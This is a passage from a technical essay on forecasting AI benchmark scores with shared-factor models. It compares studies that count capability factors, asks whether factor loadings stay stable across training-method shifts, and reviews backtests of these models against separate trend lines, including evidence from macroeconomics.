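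The researchers compared the versions by how much probability each gave to held-out scores. On a logarithmic scale, the final version beat the one-axis index by about 1,000 units, with a standard error of 33. It beat the three-axis version by 191 and the four-axis version without the extra assumptions by 107, so most of its advantage over the one-axis index came from the additional axes.

That is a big improvement, but the comparison included people and the tests on which people and models differ most, which put the one-axis index at a disadvantage. A panel of only AI models may need fewer axes. Each prediction could also use the test-taker's other scores, so this too tests gap-filling.

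The fourth axis may reflect which models took which tests more than it reflects a skill. The benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024. Older models have scores on these tests and newer models have scores on others, so the program can fit a separate axis to the older tests with little data to contradict it.

The researchers forecast each axis by extending its record at the rate of the previous 18 months. The table gives the results from the six runs that agreed.

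| Axis | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Probably above average people, below experts | Level with a single expert by spring 2027 and with top performers by mid-2028 |
| Agentic capabilities | About level with a skilled generalist | Above a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human group | None |
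| Legacy question answering | Unclear, with no recent scores | None |

In the other four runs, models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence but would soon pass every human group on the agentic axis. Solutions that fit the existing scores equally well can therefore give quite different forecasts. The forecasts also predate GPT-6 Astra, which in September 2026 scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests that define the fluid intelligence axis. The average person scores 60% on that test.

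The method forecasts each axis from its own past, so it is closer to four separate trend lines, one per factor, than to a vector autoregression. It doesn't test whether, for example, progress on the agentic axis helps predict later progress in fluid intelligence.

### Why the counts differ

Researchers disagreed about the number of factors before any of these studies, and the newer results differ at least as much. *One Capability or Many* reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks in 2023. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. Maimon and colleagues later found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

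| Data | How the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*: 84 models, 133 benchmarks | Lowest error on hidden scores | 2 |
| *One Capability or Many*: 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1, with or without date adjustment |
| The same data | Error on a removed benchmark, linear methods | Several factors beat an average |
| Kearns: 4,395 open models, 19 tasks | Parallel analysis | 5, or 6 after removing size |
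| Four-axis index: AI models and groups of people | Probability of unseen scores | 4 better than 3 or 1 |

The rules for counting factors use different criteria. Minimizing prediction error keeps any factor that improves the estimates by more than the noise it adds, even if the factor is too small to pass a parallel analysis. Maimon and colleagues counted eight factors by keeping every one with an eigenvalue above 1. In a small sample this rule keeps too many, because random data also produce eigenvalues above 1.

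The number of factors also depends on which tests are in the panel. If a panel has ten maths tests and one coding test, coding skill will look specific to that one benchmark, but with ten of each it will look like a shared factor, even though the models haven't changed.

The choice of models also affects how dominant the general factor appears. Suppose general capability has a variance of 4 across all models, and each benchmark has a specific part with a variance of 1. Any two benchmarks with loadings of 1 then have a correlation of $4/5=0.8$. General capability varies much less among frontier models. If its variance there is 0.5, the correlation falls to $0.5/1.5=0.33$. The general factor is the same in both groups, but it is far less dominant among the frontier models, which determine the frontier series.

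Because of these differences, an analyst can't simply use a number from the table as the rank of a VAR. A more basic obstacle would remain even if all the studies agreed.

### Differences between models and changes over time

Consider six imaginary models with scores in logits.

| Model | Released | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 0 | 0 |
| B | January | 1 | 1 |
| C | January | 2 | 2 |
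| D | July | 1 | 3 |
| E | July | 2 | 4 |
| F | July | 3 | 5 |

Within each month, one number per model describes both scores, so each month's scores have one factor. Across all six models, the first component of the standardised scores still explains 93% of the variation. But between January and July, the maths record rose by 1 logit and the coding record by 3, because a new training method improved coding in every model released after it.

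Now suppose that such benchmark-specific gains arrive on every benchmark at unrelated times and never fade. Each frontier series then follows its own random walk, and the coefficient matrix has full rank, as in the earlier examples. Filling gaps in a monthly snapshot would still work extremely well, but the other benchmarks would add nothing to a forecast of any one benchmark.

A snapshot of models can also have more factors than the forecasts need. Models released in the same month might specialise in coding, maths or images, which would give the snapshot at least three factors. If the industry's progress then raised every skill together, and past specialisms didn't help to predict future ones, a single factor would be enough for the forecasts. The number of factors across models therefore doesn't set a lower or upper limit on the rank of the dynamics.

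A more direct test would forecast each benchmark separately, as Hamilton and colleagues do, and then look for shared factors in the forecast errors. With 30 benchmarks and about 15 quarters, the first component could easily explain 18% of the variation in these errors even if the benchmarks had nothing in common, so its share would have to be clearly larger to suggest a shared factor.

Even if it were, the analyst would still have to check whether one quarter's shared surprise helps predict the next quarter's errors. If it doesn't, the cross-benchmark part of the forecast should have rank zero, however strongly the scores correlate.

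## Whether the factors and loadings stay the same over time

Even with the right number of factors, a factor model's forecasts rely on the factors moving as they did in the past data and on each benchmark responding to them as strongly as before. Neither condition is safe to assume, because AI developers changed how they train models during the few years that a benchmark panel covers.

### Three ways a fitted model can fail

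Suppose a one-factor model of four benchmarks predicts that the factor will rise by 0.5 next quarter. With loadings of 1.2 for maths, 1.0 for coding, 0.8 for science and 0.5 for general knowledge, the predicted gains are 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25 logits. The table gives the forecast errors (actual gain minus predicted gain) after three different changes.

| What changes | Maths | Coding | Science | General knowledge |
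|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factor rises by 0.8 instead of 0.5 | +0.36 | +0.30 | +0.24 | +0.15 |
| The loadings become 1.4, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| A new factor adds 0.3 to maths and coding | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 | 0 |

If the factor changes speed, all the forecasts are wrong in the same direction, and the errors are proportional to the loadings. The analyst can correct all of them by changing one number. If the loadings change, some forecasts are too low and others too high. The errors in the second row average zero, so a simple average of the four scores would match its forecast exactly. A new factor causes errors in one group of benchmarks but not in the others.

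Changed loadings and a new factor are hard to tell apart in practice because they can produce the same gains. If the general factor rises by 0.5 every quarter, increasing the maths loading from 1.2 to 1.8 adds 0.3 a quarter to the maths score, as would a new factor contributing 0.3 a quarter. The two could be distinguished in a quarter when the general factor does not change, since changed loadings would then cause no forecast error and a new factor still could, but frontier progress rarely pauses.

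A reduced-rank VAR fitted to deviations from trend forecasts poorly when the rate of progress changes, because it predicts that deviations will fade. In the earlier three-benchmark model, the factor keeps 75% of its value each quarter. Suppose progress speeds up, and the factor gains an extra 0.2 on its old trend every quarter. The first forecast is 0.2 too low. A year later, the factor is 0.8 above the old trend. The model forecasts that this gap will shrink to 0.6, but it grows to 1.0, so the error has doubled to 0.4. The same model fitted to quarterly changes would forecast an extra gain of 0.15 and miss by only 0.05.

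### What unstable loadings do to the estimates

Small, unrelated changes in loadings have little effect on estimates of the factor, a well-known result in econometrics. Suppose 30 benchmarks all have a loading of 1, and each loading then drifts at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average loading changes by only about $0.2/\sqrt{30}\approx0.04$, so the average score still follows the factor closely. A forecast for a single benchmark doesn't benefit from this averaging, and the benchmark's gains may now be 20% larger or smaller than the model implies. An index like the ECI could therefore remain a good summary while forecasts of individual benchmarks based on it got worse.

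The averaging fails when many loadings change together. Suppose the list of loadings changes from $\lambda$ to $\mu$ on some date. Leaving out the benchmark-specific parts, we can write the scores as

$$x_t=\lambda g_t+\mu h_t,$$

where $g_t$ equals the factor before that date and zero afterwards, and $h_t$ is zero before it and equals the factor afterwards. This is a model with two factors and constant loadings, even though only one factor was ever at work. For example, the loadings of maths and coding might change from 1 and 1 to 1.4 and 0.2. In either period alone, one component explains everything. If the factor has the same variance in both periods and the periods are equally long, the first component of the combined data explains 90% of the variation and the second explains 10%. So when a study finds a weak second component, a change in the loadings could be the reason.

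Benchmark panels are short, so dropping the data from before a change can make the estimates less accurate. Suppose one loading changed halfway through 16 quarters, and the factor's quarterly movements and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.5. Using all 16 quarters gives an estimate halfway between the old loading and the new one. Using only the last eight removes that bias but doubles the variance. The two options are about equally accurate if the loading has changed by 0.5, for example from 1.0 to 1.5. If it has changed by less, keeping the older data gives a more accurate estimate.

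### How the first component's share has changed

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such changes among 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The study divides the models into four periods and runs a separate principal component analysis for each. The main comparison uses four tests: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K and MATH for maths, and HumanEval for coding.

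| Period | Models with all four scores | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers first scaled up much the same recipe and then began to specialise, some by adding long chains of reasoning or tools. But the paper calls its statistical conclusions provisional because the samples are small. It also notes that four models are too few to confirm the second factor that seems to appear in the last period.

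The 64% figure is very weak evidence, because with only four models, the first component of four unrelated benchmarks would typically explain roughly 60% of the variance. Leading models were also near the ceiling on several of these tests by late 2024, so noise made up more of the remaining differences between their scores.

Comparing the two middle periods is more informative. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond to the four tests, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer treats this fall as real, arguing that a six-month period contains almost no upward trend. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, so progress during it could have inflated the 92%. Sampling error is also large. If all pairs of tests were equally correlated, shares of 92% and 77% would correspond to correlations of 0.90 and 0.71. With seven models, the 95% interval for a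 single correlation of 0.90 runs from 0.46 to 0.99. Parallel analysis kept one factor in both periods.

Krakauer also tracked the loadings while adding models in order of release. With four tests, the loadings stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. With five, adding the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, which the paper calls the "Great Rotation". However, removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set of 19 models rotates the component by 5.6 degrees, and removing GPT-4 rotates it by 3.4. The "Great Rotation" may therefore be mostly the influence of one unusual model on a small sample.

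A turn of 6.4 degrees would matter more for single benchmarks than for the index. The cosine of that angle is 0.994, so the old and new loadings would give almost the same ranking of models. But if only two benchmarks' loadings changed, both starting at 0.45, one could rise to 0.52 and the other fall to 0.37.

### Faster progress since 2024

The evidence for a change of speed is much stronger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several maths tests, and an index built from WeirdML results. It fits eight curves to each of these four measures, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. One of the eight is a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer) and one for all others.

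Epoch AI compared the curves by walk-forward validation and chose in advance to judge them mainly by their error over the following six months. The pair of lines did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The general conclusions were the same whether the data included only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from three large developers. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the study couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

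WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line fitted it best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of setting. The three measures that sped up mostly cover maths and programming, where reinforcement learning is easier because software can check the answers. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

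If one shared factor had simply sped up, progress on WeirdML should have sped up too. WeirdML scores rise slowly because the benchmark's slope is shallow, but doubling the factor's speed would still double their rate of increase in logits. Steady progress on WeirdML alongside faster progress elsewhere therefore suggests that the loadings changed or a new factor appeared. This evidence is weak because WeirdML is the only exception and there is little early data.

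Epoch AI also estimates that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, about five months after the estimated break in the ECI. That break date is probably imprecise because the early index values are imprecise. GPT-4's value of 125.8 has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than the entire rise from GPT-4 to o1.

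Missing a change of this size would cause large forecast errors. If the new rate is 14 points a year, the old one was about 7.4, and a forecast based on the old rate would be 6.6 points too low after a year. That is an error of 1.4 logits on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 0.5 logits on WeirdML. With a starting score of 50%, the ARC-AGI forecast would be 82% and the actual score 95%.

The break may not have been shared by the whole industry. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist argues that only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, and that OpenAI's trend became the industry's because it led the frontier at the time. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and its models took the lead. On this account, each company's rate roughly doubled once, and the frontier's rate did not quadruple. nostalgebraist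 suggests that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, tracking each company's factor separately could help a forecaster, because one company's break may be an early sign of another's.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A change in training methods could explain both the faster trend and the uneven gains. Developers pretrain a language model to predict text before they apply reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

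Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares pretraining loss with Anthropic's version of the ECI. The table shows the results for four OpenAI models, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The last column adds Epoch AI's public values from around the end of 2025.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.3 |
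| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137.2 |

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so the two scales aren't directly comparable, but they agree closely for these four models.

The first three models span 22 points on the index, though they would have nearly the same value if pretraining alone determined general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but ranks below o1 and o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but index values of 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

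This is good evidence of a second cause of progress, which may or may not be a second factor. Let $P$ stand for improvement from pretraining and $R$ for improvement from reinforcement learning. Apart from a constant, the score on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{logit}(s_b)=\alpha_bP+\beta_bR.$$

If $\beta_b=k\alpha_b$ on every benchmark, the right-hand side becomes $\alpha_b(P+kR)$. Pretraining and reinforcement learning then drive a single factor, and a forecaster only needs to know $P+kR$. A second factor exists only if reinforcement learning helps some benchmarks relatively more than pretraining does. Kaplan's comparison can't settle whether this happens because it gives each model a single index value. The steady progress on WeirdML suggests that the two effects aren't proportional, as does the finding by Hardy and colleagues that instruction tuning and model size improve different skills.

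With unequal effects, the loadings would seem to rotate whenever developers shifted effort from one stage to the other. OpenAI appears to have made such a shift. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the losses of OpenAI models released since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out data from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training stages. A one-factor model fitted to OpenAI's releases from those years would mostly estimate the $\beta_b$ loadings, but would then have to forecast a year in which pretraining contributed much more.

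*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in which case the fast decline may not continue. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but doubts that it is.

The ECI also shows no break to match the one in the loss. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). If that's right, a large gain in pretraining needn't produce an equally large gain in scores, and a forecaster couldn't convert loss into index points at a fixed rate.

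### Claude Mythos Preview

A shared factor can also jump, and the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 may be an example. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fits a straight line to the index values of its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above the line, or five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, is about 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error.

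One unusual test wouldn't raise an index of hundreds of benchmarks this much, so the jump must have affected many scores. But the jump may not have been fully general, because most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own and may favour the skills Anthropic works on most.

In a release panel, Mythos Preview is far above the trend line and the next model, Opus 4.7, is back on it. A frontier series keeps Mythos Preview's record and leaves out Opus 4.7, so a forecaster who used only that series could easily conclude that every new Anthropic model would now be five months ahead of the old trend.

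Anthropic's early estimates of the new speed depended heavily on where it placed the break. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With a break at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The second estimate mostly reflects a single new model, so it would not have been sensible to extrapolate it for a year.

More models have since made it possible to compare a single jump with a lasting speed-up. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's index, which includes unreleased models. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the points well, whereas METR's analysis counts against a jump alone. With an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, the jump and steeper slope together would put the frontier 14.4 points above the old line a year after Mythos Preview, compared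 with 5.8 for the jump alone. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 was again well above the company's best released model, and large steps this close together are hard to distinguish from faster growth.

### Whether a trend break is enough

Perhaps all of these are changes in the speed of one factor. The analyst could then keep the one-factor model and its loadings, and add a date on which the trend changes. A jump such as Mythos Preview would need one more number, for its size. The evidence supports this explanation fairly well. Krakauer's parallel analysis kept one factor in both of the periods that had enough models to test, and progress sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures at around the same time.

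The reply also makes a prediction that anyone with enough scores could check. In the one-factor equation, any two benchmarks satisfy

$$\text{logit}(s_1)=\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2}\,\text{logit}(s_2)+\text{constant}.$$

This formula doesn't include time. With Epoch AI's slopes of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, WeirdML should gain about 0.38 logits for every logit gained on ARC-AGI, whether that takes a month or a year. If newer models fall on a different line, a change in the rate of progress can't fully explain it. Epoch AI's study of acceleration didn't test this, because it fitted each measure against time rather than against the other measures.

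Comparing benchmarks with each other also avoids the problem of arbitrary spacing on the capability scale, which Lewis (2026) discusses in *General capability*. Stretching the scale could make the 2024 break disappear, but it would not change the relationship between WeirdML and ARC-AGI scores.

Even if the loadings never change, a trend break is easier to add to a model afterwards than in time to improve its forecasts. Epoch AI separated reasoning models from other models in a 2026 study, when reasoning models were already known to have been important. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to fit. After the break, the frontier would have moved away from the old trend line by about 1.65 ECI points a quarter. If a record score has a standard error of about 2 points, as the interval for Claude Fable 5 implies, the gap would take two to three quarters to become statistically significant,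 even if the old trend were known exactly.

Longer forecasts also have to allow for future breaks. At 14 points a year, the ECI would rise by 28 points in two years, but by 42 if that rate doubled after the first year. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, this 14-point difference is 2.9 logits, enough to raise a score from 50% to 95%.

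## Whether shared-factor forecasts beat separate forecasts

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published forecasts of AI benchmark series from a VAR, a reduced-rank VAR or a dynamic factor model, so no direct comparison exists between such a model and separate trend lines forecasting the same future scores. The closest substitute is a 2025 backtest that compared a single component with a separate curve for each benchmark. Economists have run much longer comparisons of this kind on their own data.

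### What most AI studies leave out

Gap-filling studies, including BenchPress's test on later models, rely on scores that a forecaster doesn't have yet. *One Capability or Many* gives a rough idea of how much those scores help. On its four benchmarks of professional work, release timing and training scale explained 46% of the variance, while the average of the other 11 scores explained 77%.

Epoch AI validated trend curves by forecasting six months ahead, but it treated each measure separately. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolates its single factor by 1.65 units to October 2028, a forecast nobody can check yet.

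In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) apply ordinary time-series methods to fixed models as the test questions change. They sorted the questions in 12 datasets by date, gave them to 19 open models, and treated each model's accuracy on successive months or years of questions as a series. Predicting that the next period would match the latest one cut the average absolute error by about a third on yearly series and a fifth on monthly ones, compared with averaging all past periods. On monthly series, every method that modelled how scores changed over time, including simple exponential smoothing, had even lower error.

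None of these methods used one dataset to forecast another, so the study can't show whether shared factors help. It does show how much the choice of baseline matters, since a factor model that beats a long-run average may still lose to a forecast that starts from the latest score.

### A backtest on 38 models

The component approach to AI forecasting comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, which Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto published in 2024. They calculated principal components from a table of models and benchmarks, and the first explained around 80% of the variance. As Kearns describes the method, the components then predict a model's score on another task through an S-curve:

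$$\text{score}=\sigma(\beta'S_m+\alpha).$$

Here $S_m$ holds the components for model $m$. To use the method on a new family of models, someone must first test members of that family on several benchmarks.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) turned this into a forecast by predicting the component from release dates. They compared six methods, each of which starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two of the methods use an S-curve to predict the score directly from that input. On the logit scale, the version that uses dates is a separate straight line for each benchmark, so it comes close to a forecast that assumes progress is benchmark-specific.

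The other four methods have two steps. A straight line first predicts an intermediate measure of general capability $z$, and an S-curve then converts it into a score:

$$z=c\times\text{date}+d,\qquad \text{score}=\sigma(ez+f).$$

The intermediate measure is either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

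The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks (IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH Level 5, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro). Pimpale and colleagues divided the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They forecast the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting every method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for frontier models only, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

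| Route to the score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the first component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Predicting the component from the date, and then the score from the component, gave a mean squared error 57% lower than predicting the score directly from the date, which cuts the typical error by about a third. This is the best available evidence that a shared factor improves forecasts of AI benchmarks. But an intermediate measure doesn't always help. When the forecasts started from training compute, predicting Elo ratings first was much worse than predicting scores directly.

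Part of the gain probably comes from using more data. The direct curves use only frontier models, while the S-curves in the two-step methods use every model in the training data. This is an advantage of having a capability scale, because weaker models can help show how steep a benchmark's curve is. This advantage doesn't show that a change in one benchmark helps predict a later change in another, which a VAR needs.

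There are also very few frontier models. If three models in each test group set a record on a benchmark, that benchmark's error would be calculated from nine scores. The same few models would set many of the records on the other five benchmarks, so the six are not independent tests. Some test windows lasted only two months, and a group with no frontier model dropped out. The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be chance, and even the larger difference between 0.082 and 0.125 is uncertain.

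The comparison also does not include a forecast that starts from the latest record. A line fitted to all past records can pass well above or below the latest one, which makes a two-month forecast much less accurate. A forecaster who added a little growth to the latest record might have beaten all six methods.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three benchmarks for AI agents: SWE-bench Verified, the cybersecurity test Cybench, and RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research. They predicted Elo from date and then score from Elo, because nearly all frontier models had Elo ratings but many lacked benchmark scores.

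Their low-elicitation forecast assumed a simple scaffold with a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor. Their high-elicitation forecast also used the best results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

Anthropic's reports allow a rough check. The company reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified with only a shell and a file editor, and 82.0% with several parallel attempts and a method for choosing among them. In November, it reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same benchmark. It also reported that Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench challenges with ten attempts at each.

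| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Nearest reported score | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 77.2% | +1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 82.0% | −0.4 |
| Cybench, low | 55% | 76.5% (ten attempts) | about +1.0 |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 76.5% (ten attempts) | about +0.5 |

The Cybench comparison is only approximate, because ten attempts give a higher score than one, while a newer model might have scored higher by January. The RE-Bench forecast was 0.73, where 1 is the expert baseline. The leading developers didn't generally report RE-Bench averages, so there is no clear result to compare the forecast with.

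The two low-elicitation forecasts were too low by similar amounts, as we would expect if general capability had risen faster than the forecast assumed. The paper warned of this possibility, because most of its data came from models that predated large-scale reasoning. However, the high-elicitation forecasts missed in opposite directions, and faster general progress can't explain why the SWE-bench Verified result was below its forecast.

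Scaffolds may explain much of the difference. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moving from the simple scaffold to the best one added 1.2 logits on SWE-bench Verified. For Sonnet 4.5, parallel attempts added only 0.3. If newer models gain less from their scaffolds, a trend fitted to simple-scaffold scores will be too low, and one fitted to leaderboard records may be too high. Developers had put much less work into scaffolds for Cybench, so its two forecasts were only 11 points apart to begin with.

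So the forecast errors seem partly shared and partly specific to each benchmark, but two benchmarks are too few to estimate the proportions. An analyst can't easily check the first step on its own, because Elo ratings depend on which models are in the pool. The paper also published no date-only forecasts for these benchmarks, so we can't tell from them whether separate curves would have done better.

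### The record in economics

Economists have had far more data for this comparison. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, summarised 215 monthly US series with a few principal components and used them to forecast eight important ones. For a horizon of $h$ months, the forecasting equation is

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\alpha_h+\beta_h'F_t+\gamma_h(L)\,y_t,$$

where $F_t$ holds the factors and $\gamma_h(L)\,y_t$ is a weighted sum of the series' own current and past values. They started in 1970 with data from 1959 onwards, made a forecast, added a month of data, re-estimated everything and repeated this until 1998. The data were the revised figures, which real forecasters in those years wouldn't have had.

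The table shows mean squared errors at 12 months, divided by those of an autoregression that uses only the series' own past. Values below 1 mean the factors helped.

| Series | Factors only | One factor and own past | Two factors and own past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.52 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| Personal income | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
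| Employment | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| Consumer prices | 1.30 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Consumption deflator | 1.40 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Consumer prices without food and energy | 1.55 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Producer prices | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

For the four measures of real activity, one factor added almost nothing, but two captured most of the available improvement, and the series' own past values were hardly needed. For the four price series, forecasts from the factors alone were much worse than a simple autoregression. Adding each series' own past values fixed this, and one factor was then enough. Benchmarks would behave like these price series if benchmark-specific gains lasted.

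The gains for real activity often grew with the horizon. When the model could also use past values of the factors, the relative error for industrial production was 0.69 at six months and 0.57 at 12 and 24 months. Three-variable VARs barely improved on the autoregressions, so using more than one series wasn't enough by itself.

*Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, by contrast, found that factors improved short-horizon forecasts of growth in output and investment, two series that are especially hard to forecast. The factors didn't extend how far ahead the forecasts had any value.

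Reduced-rank VARs have a more modest record. Bernardini and Cubadda (2013), in *Macroeconomic forecasting and structural analysis through regularized reduced-rank regression*, forecast 20 monthly US series, fitting every model to the latest ten years of data. To stabilise the estimates, they replaced the sample covariance matrix $S$ with

$$Z=\alpha D+(1-\alpha)S,$$

where $D$ keeps only the variances and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=1$, the other series have no influence and each series' forecast is its own average. Applied to changes in logit scores, this shrinks the forecast for every benchmark towards its latest score plus its average gain, which is exactly what a separate drift predicts.

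The next table gives each method's total error across the 20 series from the full sample (1960 to 2011), scaled so that separate autoregressions score 100. All three factor methods use the same criterion to set the number of factors.

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced-rank VAR with shrinkage | 101 | 96 | 94 | 93 |
| Reduced-rank VAR without shrinkage | 109 | 102 | 106 | 115 |
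| Principal components | 105 | 106 | 111 | 103 |
| Unrestricted VAR | 140 | 166 | 168 | 187 |

Only the version with shrinkage beat separate forecasts, and only at horizons of three months or longer. A stricter criterion for adding factors lowered its 12-month figure to 87 but raised its one-month figure to 119. In the calmer years from 1985 to 2007, every multivariate method's one-month forecasts were at least about 10% worse than those of the autoregressions.

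Carriero, Kapetanios and Marcellino (2011), in *Forecasting large datasets with Bayesian reduced rank multivariate models*, similarly report that combining shrinkage with a low rank improved forecasts substantially more than using either alone. Yet Bernardini and Cubadda note that even in that study no multivariate model beat separate autoregressions one or two steps ahead. They suggest that common components can themselves give each series a simple model of its own, which is easy to estimate well, whereas a good joint model of many series is hard to estimate.

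Some comparisons leave out a single-series autoregression, so they can't show whether shared factors beat separate forecasts. For example, Peña and Yohai forecast consumer prices in 20 euro-area countries one month ahead, and their core components had a mean squared error 19% lower than that of a rival component method.

Economic data also show that series can move together and still be hard to predict. Cubadda and Hecq fitted a model with eight common components to 211 US series over 242 quarters. Current and past common shocks accounted for 83% of the variation in output growth and 90% of the variation in inflation, but past data predicted only 40% and 22% of the variation, respectively. Benchmarks could easily show the same gap between shared and predictable variation.

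There may also be less for a factor model to predict in AI than in an economy. Recessions and recoveries last several quarters and affect many series, so a factor can pick up a downturn while it is still under way. Frontier scores have no recessions, so a factor model would have to get its advantage from changes in the speed of progress, and the benchmark panel contains very few of those.

### The backtest that would settle it

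A decisive test would make all the methods forecast the same benchmarks from the same dates, at horizons of 3, 6 and 12 months. The natural baseline is a separate drift for each benchmark, which adds its average past gain to its latest record. An analyst can write the reduced-rank VAR so that it contains this baseline as a special case:

$$\Delta y_{t+1}=\mu+AB'(\Delta y_t-\mu)+e_{t+1},$$

where $\Delta y_t$ holds the quarterly changes in logits and $\mu$ their averages. At rank zero, the second term vanishes and only the separate drifts remain.

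| Method | How it forecasts a benchmark | What a win over separate drifts would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | Projects one index and reads the score off the benchmark's curve | General capability is enough, and deviations from the curve fade |
| Reduced-rank VAR, ranks 1 to 4 | Adds the effect of a few combinations of recent changes | Recent changes on some benchmarks help to predict others |
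| Factor model with own-lag terms | Projects the factors and lets each benchmark keep part of its own deviation | Shared factors help, but specific gains last |

The test should report results for all four ranks, because choosing one in advance is risky. In simulations by Cubadda and Hecq, one published selection rule selected about two components on average even when the data had no low-rank structure.

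At each forecast date, every method may use only scores that were public by then. The choice of benchmarks must follow the same rule, because an analyst who picks the 30 tests still in use at the end of 2026 has used information about which tests would last. Current ECI values are also unsuitable as inputs because Epoch AI refits the index with later scores. The analyst would have to re-estimate the index at each forecast date.

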